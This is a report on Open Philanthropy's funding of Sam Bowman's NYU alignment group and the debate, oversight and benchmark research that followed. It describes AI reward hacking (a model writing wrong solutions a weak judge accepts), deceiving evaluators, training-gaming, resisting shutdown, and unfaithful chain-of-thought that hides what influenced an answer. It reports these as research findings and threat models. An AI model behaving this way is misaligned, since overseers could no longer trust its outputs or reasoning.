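# Open Philanthropy's grants to Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University: what they paid for and what came of them

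## The 2022 grants and the NYU group they helped start

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that gives away mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after making the grants described below. One of its long-standing causes is reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence, and in 2022 it began funding such work by Sam Bowman, a professor of linguistics, data science and computer science at New York University (NYU). Bowman's work was on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intend. He used this money and some from other sources to start the NYU Alignment Research Group, where about a dozen researchers ran experiments on language models and on the people who have to check those models' answers.

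Bowman was new to alignment but had spent years building tests for language software. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he led the collection of the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, which has about 500,000 pairs of sentences. Paid online workers read a sentence and wrote one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. Programs then had to tell the three apart. In an interview with Potts (2023), *Podcast episode*, Bowman recalled managing these workers for eight to ten weeks and later worrying that programs had soon scored highly on the data without seeming very impressive as language tools. At NYU, he and Adina Williams responded with MultiNLI, which set the same task across ten kinds of text, from news articles to telephone calls. He also helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks on which researchers ranked their models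 before ChatGPT, and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. Most of this work depended on hiring people to write and check language data, as the alignment experiments later would.

### Scalable oversight, debate and sandwiching

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model translates English into a language that none of the raters can read, they can reward a translation for looking assured but not for being accurate. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems when the supervisor cannot tell right from wrong unaided. Bowman (2023) describes the goal in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* as getting correct answers from language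 models to "factual questions no human could otherwise answer".

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one method, debate, in 2018. Two informed parties argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge decides between them. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports Bowman's first experiment with the format. One question was about a science-fiction story: what shows that its hero, a retiring space pilot, is humble? One writer argued that he showed it by not expecting anyone in a bar to treat him as a celebrity. Another argued that he showed it by his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. Each quoted different lines from the story as support. The judge had 90 seconds with the story and had to choose an answer.

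The hope is that anyone who argues for a false answer faces an opponent with the knowledge and motive to expose it. In a finished system, the judge's verdict would also train the debaters. In the spoken version of *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman gave the example of a judge who is 75% confident in answer A. The model arguing for A receives a small reward, and its opponent receives a small penalty.

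Any such method is hard to test on questions that nobody can answer, because nobody can mark the results. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using questions that experts can answer but the participants cannot. Julian Michael, a researcher in the NYU group, explained in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the experimenter tries to raise non-experts to expert level, rather than people to a superhuman level. For example, someone without medical training might answer medical questions with the help of a chatbot that knows more medicine but sometimes invents things, and a doctor would then mark the answers. If a new way of questioning the chatbot brings the layperson up to the doctor's standard, the method may also help where no doctor knows the answer, though the experiment cannot test this.

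### What the funder asked for

Bowman's main grant came out of an open competition. Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy posted the call on the forum LessWrong on 28 October 2021, as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, with a deadline the following January. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Bergal and her colleague Nick Beckstead set out the worry behind it: AI systems more capable than people might acquire aims that lead them to seek and keep power. Training on human feedback might fail to prevent this, they wrote, because

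- the system's behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate;
- the system learns to deceive the people who evaluate it;
- the system behaves well in training but competently pursues a wrong aim in new situations;
- the system behaves well in training on purpose, so that its developers will deploy it.

Open Philanthropy invited proposals in four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, techniques for enhancing human feedback, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), and truthful and honest AI.

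Bowman's award fell under the second, and Ajeya Cotra described what Open Philanthropy wanted there in *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*. She began with the problem that a model trained on a simple measure such as profit may find perverse ways to raise it, while human raters can penalise only the misconduct they understand. A clever model could avoid open theft but still enter into financial contracts so intricate that they amount to theft. If raters marked down everything they failed to understand, they would produce a much less useful model, which competitors trained on profit might then displace. Cotra's suggestions included training "helper" models to point out flaws in another model's statements, and splitting a hard judgement into smaller questions. She was especially interested in proposals that fine-tuned a large language model, had non-experts judge tasks requiring expertise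 in law, medicine or physics, or measured how results improve as people put in more work. A debate with a lay judge closely fits her interest in non-expert judges, but experiments with only human debaters do not meet her interest in fine-tuning.

By default, applicants could ask for up to $1 million over at most two years. They had to describe their planned steps and the outcome they hoped for, and explain how that outcome would help avoid the failures listed above or otherwise make a loss of human control less likely. Open Philanthropy promised to examine this explanation critically. Grantees had to send it a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. It would not renew grants, though it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones.

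These terms give a standard for judging the grants that followed. Cotra asked for projects that "develop and test" ways of improving on plain human feedback, so a sound experiment in which a method failed would still have given the funder part of what it wanted. The harder requirement is to show how a result with today's readers and models applies to controlling much more capable systems.

### The grants

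Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients of the competition's grants, which totaled $14,459,002 and were awarded in April 2022. Bowman is one of seven recipients under "Techniques for enhancing human feedback". Open Philanthropy did not publish the amount each recipient received.

Open Philanthropy raised the pool to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and a further revision in May 2025 brought it to $16,604,737. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gives the May 2025 total. Four people with no institution listed dropped off the list of names, and four university researchers joined it. Bowman stayed on throughout, but because other names changed, his share cannot be inferred from the increases.

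Bowman's share is unknown. No figure has been found on the grant pages, Bowman's website or NYU's announcements, though the tax returns of the foundations behind the grant may list one. An even split of the original pool would have given each named recipient about $600,000, and the default maximum was $1 million. Bowman probably received a roughly similar amount, but the funder allowed exceptions to the maximum and had no reason to divide the money evenly.

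In June 2022, Open Philanthropy made a second, much smaller grant of $40,000 over three years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that provides practical support to university researchers. The grant was for a project led by Bowman "to develop a dataset and accompanying methods for language model alignment research" (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*, 2022). Open Philanthropy did not name the dataset. It changed the grant amount in April 2024, apparently from $30,000.

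Open Philanthropy's records show no other grant to Bowman. They list nine grants made directly to NYU, on subjects ranging from fish welfare to urban expansion in Ethiopia, but no separate alignment grant to him. There is also no sign of the larger follow-on grant that the competition had described as possible for outstanding work, though Bowman had long been on leave at the AI company Anthropic by the time a two-year award would have run out.

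Some of the money that went to NYU for AI research was for He He, a computer scientist there who worked with Bowman on QuALITY. He He is listed separately in the 2022 pool, under "Truthful and honest AI". The only AI project among the nine direct grants is a $2,077,350 award for a benchmark of how well AI agents carry out cyber operations. Open Philanthropy named Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He as its leaders and funded it through a different call for proposals. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) dates the award to July 2024. Counting it toward Bowman's funding would inflate the total several times over.

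### The group

Bowman began hiring in May 2022, the month after the main award. He wanted to set up a research centre at NYU like the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but devoted to experiments, mostly with large language models. He told applicants that the initial funding was coming from Open Philanthropy, for a first project inspired by the 2018 debate proposal. He was willing to match industry salaries for the right person, and a few thoughtful forum posts could be enough to qualify for the most junior position. He also warned that he would be a less hands-on mentor in the coming year because he would be a visitor at Anthropic, so the first recruits had to be fairly independent.

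He explained his reasons at greater length in an introductory post on the NYU website. He wrote that models had matched human scores on most of the language benchmarks researchers had trusted in 2018 or 2019, and that much of the progress had come by accident. Nobody had designed GPT-3 to reason step by step, for example. He thought that another decade or so at this pace could plausibly bring human-like performance in most language use, reasoning and planning. He also argued that a system that pursued almost any goal hard enough would have reason to acquire power and to keep people from switching it off.

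In one of his examples, which is directly relevant to oversight, developers use human feedback to train a model to be truthful. A weak model may learn to try to tell the truth, but a model that understands its own situation may instead learn to say whatever its developers believe. The raters would see the same good answers from both models until a question came up that the raters were wrong about.

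The post named five lines of work:

- strategies such as debate, which use a model's own abilities, even unreliable ones, to help people supervise it;
- sandwiching experiments;
- studies of generalisation, for instance whether a model trained to be truthful on easy questions stays truthful on hard ones;
- studies of how far a model's stated reasoning can diverge from what it actually does;
- ways to understand and communicate how hard alignment is, including benchmarks and competitions.

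Bowman wrote that university labs are mostly labels for clusters of people within existing departments, and that the NYU alignment group was a signal that he and about a dozen others had committed themselves to the subject. By early 2023 the group's stated focus was scalable oversight. NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment* offered at least $90,000 a year and access to 30 or more high-end graphics processors "on a good day". At that salary, $1 million would pay for about eleven researcher-years before benefits, university overheads and payments to participants, and the $40,000 dataset grant would cover less than six months.

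### The other funders

Open Philanthropy was one of several backers of the group, and Bowman's post said that "some of our funding" came from it. On his website, Bowman listed it with the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) CAREER programme and a Google research programme as sources of new funding for data collection and crowdsourcing. Parrish and colleagues' paper on their first debate experiment appeared in the same month as the Open Philanthropy award. They thanked Samsung, Apple, the NSF, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, who gave on the recommendation of the philanthropic programme Schmidt Futures, but did not mention Open Philanthropy.

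When the group ran its larger debate experiment in 2023, the Schmidts and the same two NSF grants were still funding the work. Open Philanthropy had joined them, and OpenAI provided free use of its models. The paper's acknowledgements list the funders but not what each one paid for. Schmidt money may have covered a researcher's salary while Open Philanthropy's covered the student debaters. In that case the experiment needed both, and crediting each funder with the whole result would count it twice. Or the money may have been interchangeable, and Bowman would have paid the debaters from another grant if Open Philanthropy had turned him down. Bowman's team had already designed, run and written up an earlier debate study with other funding before the 2022 award could have paid for it, so Open Philanthropy could have paid for this work to continue and grow, but not to begin.

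## The debate experiments, 2022 to 2026

Bowman's group ran three studies of debate between people in 2022 and 2023. The first two found that reading opposing arguments did not help judges. In the third, judges who heard two debaters were right more often than judges who heard one advocate. Later experiments replaced the human debaters with language models, some of which were trained to win.

### QuALITY and the single-turn study

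All three NYU studies used QuALITY. Most of its texts are science-fiction stories, each with about 20 multiple-choice questions. Reading a story takes roughly 20 minutes, so a sandwiching experiment can use people who have read it as experts and people who haven't as non-experts. For the debates, the researchers kept only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

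For the first study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers. Each wrote up to 500 characters in favour of an assigned answer, picked one to three supporting quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose that answer. The team released 2,944 of these arguments, half of them for wrong answers. It then recruited 194 judges on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them 90 seconds per question. Judges saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments.

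Judges did best with the story and quotations, and worst with the story alone. Adding the arguments did not improve their results. Clicking on a quotation took judges to that place in the story, which probably helped them use the 90 seconds well. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges reported mistrusting the arguments.

The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the false argument. Bowman took the result as only slight evidence against debate and planned to add rebuttals. Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, strongly suspected that longer debates could handle these questions. If they could not, he thought that would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning.

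Beth Barnes, who had run human debate experiments at OpenAI, was less hopeful about this kind of question. In her own trials with a short story, debaters disagreed over whether a passage hinted at something, and often could not say which words had given them that impression. The evidence might also be spread across ten quotations that each proved little. She guessed, however, that the NYU debates had failed simply because they were too short. Bowman accepted that debate would fail on some questions, but wanted to know whether it would at least end in a draw instead of a wrong verdict.

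### Adding a rebuttal

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adding counter-arguments would help. Professional writers wrote the counter-arguments in response to the original arguments. The judges were the best 16 of 32 people in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes per judgment. They could also abstain, and under the first payment scheme abstaining paid better on average unless they were at least 60% sure of their answer.

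Under that scheme, judges were right 72.8% of the time with first-round arguments and 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations. After the counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time, against 74.8% for second judgments without arguments. The team then changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more, but arguments still did not help. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

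Poor writing does not seem to explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and each type averaged above 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they attacked.

The questions may be part of the explanation. Parrish and colleagues found that some had one true answer and one plainly false one, while others, such as those about a story's mood, had two answers that a writer could reasonably defend. Barnes had described a similar difficulty. The judges could also look through the story themselves, so they may not have needed the debaters much.

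Neither paper credits Open Philanthropy, though the second has no acknowledgements at all. The second paper appeared six months after the main award, so the grant could have contributed to it, but there is no evidence that it did.

### The 2023 study

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let only the debaters read the story. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the NYU debate team, six of the researchers, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Participants both debated and judged, but nobody judged two questions about the same story.

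The judge first gave a probability for each answer. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns writing up to 750 characters each, and a debater could use up to 250 of those for quotations. The judge could ask questions, and after every round the judge updated the probabilities and decided whether to continue.

The researchers ranked judges by their average score under this formula:

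score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gives to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with p = 0.7 scores about −0.51. A judge who continues twice and reaches p = 0.9 scores higher, about −0.25, which is −0.15 for the probability minus 0.10 for the two extra rounds.

The logarithm also rewards judges for reporting their actual confidence. If a judge is 70% sure, reporting 70% gives an expected score of about −0.88 before the penalty for length, while reporting 90% gives about −1.10, because the judge loses many more points for a mistake.

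The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was correct. The researchers meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to sound right to people who cannot check its answers. They also ran both formats with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

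| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Debate was also quicker, and judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancy. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were ambiguous or wrong.

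The judges did worse by score than by accuracy. A judge who stopped at the start and gave each answer 50% would score −1, and only judges in human debate did better than that on average. Judges in the other three settings were usually right, but confident mistakes greatly lowered their scores, because giving 95% to the wrong answer loses more than four points.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated quotations it had already given, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it defended a right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer misled the judge in 40% of cases.

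The team also examined every human session that the judge got wrong, about 25 in each format. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. More practice could reduce both problems. In 52% of the failed consultancies, however, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilful consultant would make this worse.

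Michael and colleagues therefore expected debate to improve as AI systems became more capable, and consultancy to get worse. The accuracy figures fit this prediction. When people argued instead of GPT-4, accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the prediction rests more on the analysis of mistakes than on these figures.

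This is the only one of the three studies whose researchers thank Open Philanthropy. They credit Bowman with obtaining the funding and contributing to the direction, design and writing.

### The dispute over the 2023 result

One critic called this effectively a negative result. The samples were small, only one comparison between debate and consultancy was significant, and p = 0.04 is weak evidence. The critic suspected that academic incentives had led the researchers to present a mediocre finding as promising.

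Michael replied that he saw the result as positive and would have said so in the paper if he had not. The group's record supports him on incentives, since it had already published two failures under titles that announced them. He argued that debate needed harder questions and stronger debaters, and pointed to GPQA, the group's new set of science questions. Another of the researchers wrote that many of the mistakes in debates came from careless judging. He and Michael had judged 36 human debates between them without an error, and he thought more careful judges could raise accuracy to at least 90%. However, both men had helped design the experiment, and picking out the two best judges afterwards makes any method look better.

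The critic was right about the statistics. The sample sizes and percentages give a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 21 points for the advantage of debate. When the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487, above the 0.025 threshold that a standard correction for even two comparisons would set. The conditions also ran at different times. Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June, after some participants had changed. The experiment needed repeating, but its best estimate was still a sizeable benefit, and calling that close to zero understates it.

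The positive result is consistent with the two earlier ones because the comparisons differ. In 2022, the researchers compared quotations accompanied by arguments with quotations alone, whereas in 2023 they compared two advocates with a single advocate who was wrong half the time. Debaters might add nothing to a good selection of quotations from both sides and still be far better than a single advocate who can omit inconvenient ones. The 2023 study had no condition with quotations alone, so it could not show whether the arguments helped.

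### Replacing people with models

Within months, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the closest thing to a repeat in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used QuALITY, hid the story from the judges and borrowed the NYU consultancy condition, but language models did all the arguing. To make the arguments more persuasive, the team had a model write up to 16 versions of each and kept the one that another model predicted a judge would prefer. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The gap between debate and consultancy was again ten points, but the statistical support was stronger (p = 0.001 when judges read a finished transcript). Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

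The team also varied the models' skill, using other models as judges. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The NYU group had predicted this pattern from its mistakes. Khan and colleagues warned that the result may depend on quotations that the judge can trust, since a debater could otherwise invent a different story. Their models' training had also encouraged honesty, so deliberately deceptive models might behave differently.

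Bowman was one of the advisers on this study, under his Anthropic affiliation. Most of the work was done outside NYU, and Open Philanthropy does not appear in the acknowledgements. The result therefore cannot be credited directly to the grant, although the study depended on methods from the experiment that the grant had helped fund.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael at NYU trained a model to debate, which came closer to what Cotra had asked for than any of the experiments with human debaters. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on transcripts from the two earlier studies. They also trained a GPT-4 model on the human judges' decisions so that it could judge thousands of new debates.

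The debating model then played against itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. The judge's final confidence in the debater's answer became the reward for each speech, averaged over the possible continuations. Training then pushed the model towards the better speech, by an amount that depended on the difference in rewards. The target probability of preferring speech 1 to speech 2 was

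σ(7 × (r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two speeches led to confidence of 0.8 and 0.6, the model learned to prefer the first with a probability of about 0.8. At no point in this stage did it need to know which answer was correct.

The judge's accuracy rose by four points as the debaters improved, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Models trained as consultants became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as it had before training, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more.

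The researchers also added stronger forms of consultancy, to find out which part of debate was useful. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right

- 68% of the time with one consultant;
- 72% when the researchers averaged its separate verdicts on two opposing consultants;
- 75% when it read both consultants together;
- 77% with debate.

Because the opposing consultants never saw each other's arguments, seven of debate's nine points of advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides. Debates with one turn, which allowed no rebuttal, worked as well as debates with two. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which debaters stay honest because an opponent can expose their lies. The rebuttals may have been too weak to matter, or the judge may have been unable to use them.

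Arnesen and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, the Schmidts, the NSF and others for supporting Bowman. They trained both the debater and the judge on the transcripts and judgments from 2023, so the earlier funding had produced training data as well as a result.

### Beyond hidden stories

In all of these positive results, the debaters could read something the judge could not. A future system might instead be better than its supervisor at reasoning about facts that both can see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. But on tasks without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

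In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argued that assigning the consultant a side at random makes consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant often has to defend an answer it would never have given. In their version, a model proposes its own solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Coefficient Giving funded this work, which built on Arnesen's code from NYU.

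Two newer studies tested people who already held opinions, unlike the NYU judges of science-fiction stories. In one, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, including Michael, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants' accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was large for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant, partly because consultancy helped them too.

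Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, without giving the debaters any hidden text. They recruited human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. This is a real improvement, but only from below chance to not far above it, and a supervisor who is wrong two times in five would still be a poor guide for training. Among the model judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate, but most of the others did not clearly benefit.

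### Where debate stands now

Debate has better evidence behind it than in 2022 and is now a plausible part of training AI systems, but it has not become a dependable way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. People usually judge better after a debate than after hearing a single advocate who was assigned a side. Much of that benefit comes from seeing the evidence for both sides, and the evidence that long exchanges of rebuttals help is still weak.

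The most direct test of debate as a training method came from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers then trained the same model as a critic too, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution.

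With the critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer, and the model kept most of what it had learned. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The added stability was more useful than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

Debate worked only with extra rules, however. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. The researchers expect a model to learn to fool the judge unless rules like this restrict the players. They chose mathematics because they could check the answers, but they most want to use debate on tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended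 research.

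## GPQA and other evaluation work, 2022 to 2026

Alongside the debate experiments, the NYU group built tests of what language models know and whether people can trust their written reasoning. The best known is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. The group made it for oversight experiments, but developers and testing firms have mostly used it to rank models.

### Building GPQA

QuALITY questions are hard for a judge only when the judge can't read the story. In November 2023, David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues in the NYU group released GPQA, a set of questions that stay hard even without withholding information. People who had or were studying for a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions in their own field. Other experts in that field answered them, and skilled non-experts then tried them with unrestricted access to the web.

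The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the non-experts 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 39% at best. LabIndex, an online index of AI benchmarks, lists the experts' accuracy as 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. The gap between the two groups makes the questions suitable for sandwiching.

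A score of 65% also means that experts often disagreed with the question's writer, and some of those questions may have been ambiguous or wrong. Most testers therefore use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the checking experts answered these questions correctly, while at most one of three non-experts did.

### From oversight tool to leaderboard

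Models improved quickly on Diamond. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recorded 35% for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, and 47% for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 60% in September 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 reached 87% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers.

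Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, compares these scores with the human figures of 65% and 34%, which come from the full set of questions. The researchers picked the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly, so the models' lead over experts is smaller than it looks. The set is public, so the models may also have benefited from seeing the questions during training. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If so, a model could score 96% only by matching some faulty answers.

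GPQA can no longer distinguish between the best models. In Vals AI's results of 1 September 2026, the top ten models scored within 2.3 percentage points of one another, a difference of four or five questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and recommends tests that take longer, use images, are harder to grade or go beyond what human experts can do.

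GPQA Diamond is still useful for testing weaker models, whose scores in the same table go down to 27%, and for comparisons over time. Epoch AI includes it among the 59 benchmarks behind its general index of AI capability. Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of ready-made tests, also has a version, *GPQA*.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) used Diamond for work closer to oversight. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, they tested programs meant to spot errors in a model's reasoning. On Diamond and three other benchmarks, they replaced each final answer with the correct one, or deleted it, and left the reasoning unchanged. A program that judged the reasoning should have performed about as well as before. Several performed very differently, which suggests that they had relied on the answer. This kind of experiment needs only right and wrong solutions, which weaker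 models still produce.

Oversight experiments with GPQA are hard to find. Michael had suggested using it for debate, but Arnesen and colleagues returned to QuALITY. Most debate research since then has used stories, mathematics, code, logic or disputed factual claims. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) was meant to make different oversight methods comparable, and its experiment used 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Cost may be one reason for avoiding GPQA, because only people with advanced training can argue well for a wrong answer in quantum mechanics, and they are expensive to hire.

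The experiment Rein and colleagues had in mind has also become harder to run. A layperson who copied GPT-6 Astra's answers would now score 96% on Diamond, which leaves almost no room for an oversight method to improve accuracy. Researchers would have to use a weaker model, or tell a strong one to defend wrong answers, as in consultancy. They also could no longer give the non-experts free use of the web, because it now includes chatbots that can answer the questions.

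### The "Safetywashing" criticism

If general progress in AI raises the score on a safety benchmark, a developer can present an ordinary improvement as a gain in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far general progress raised scores on many safety benchmarks, and used GPQA and QuALITY as their examples from scalable oversight.

They began by giving each of 26 chat models a capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 common tests of knowledge and reasoning and put all the tests on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

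capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's rescaled result on a test and w is that test's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

Ren and colleagues then compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

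where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models come in the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. Identical orders give 100%, and exactly opposite orders give −100%.

The correlation was 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY. Correlations with the amount of computing used to train the models were similar, at 77.2% and 91.6%. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure both datasets are capability tests. Some safety benchmarks gave very different results. For example, more capable models generally did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion (−66.8%).

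The figures are convincing, but judging the two datasets by them overlooks what the datasets are for. Ren and colleagues quote the GPQA researchers' hope that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Such an experiment measures how much a method improves the judge's verdicts, and the model's own score is only part of the set-up. The model has to know more than the judge, so it isn't a flaw that stronger models do better on the questions. Testing firms also present GPQA as a measure of knowledge and reasoning, and the correlation supports that description.

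This reply does not fully answer Ren and colleagues' second complaint, that oversight methods developed on such datasets are often just ways of getting more correct answers, which any developer would want anyway. The objection applies to debate when it is used to raise a model's accuracy in mathematics, but less so when the experimenter assigns a model the wrong answer and measures whether the judge is misled, because general progress could make that problem worse.

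### Explanations that leave out the real reason

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor could check this reasoning for signs of trouble, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin of NYU, with Michael, Bowman and Ethan Perez, tested whether such reasoning is faithful in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

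"Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023) tested changes to prompts that should not have affected the models' answers. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)", and in another, the user suggested an answer. When the prompt favoured a wrong answer, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote arguments for that answer without mentioning what had influenced them.

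*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) shows how a biased prompt changed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about an oil spill. With a neutral prompt, the model reasoned that a spill reduces the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured a different option, it argued that the oil could break down and increase them. Either explanation could seem plausible on its own. The team checked 1,040 biased answers from several models by hand and found that, for most kinds of bias, the explanations never mentioned the bias. When a user had suggested the answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned the suggestion 4% of the time.

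Chua's team, which included Turpin, Michael and Bowman, then tried to remove the problem through training. They first had GPT-3.5 answer questions with neutral prompts and saved its reasoning. They then added a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer to each question, and trained the model to give its original reasoning anyway. This training didn't require knowing the correct answers. They measured success by how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. For two biases, they instead measured how often the model changed its answer.

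| Source of bias | GPT-3.5 | Extra training without bias | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

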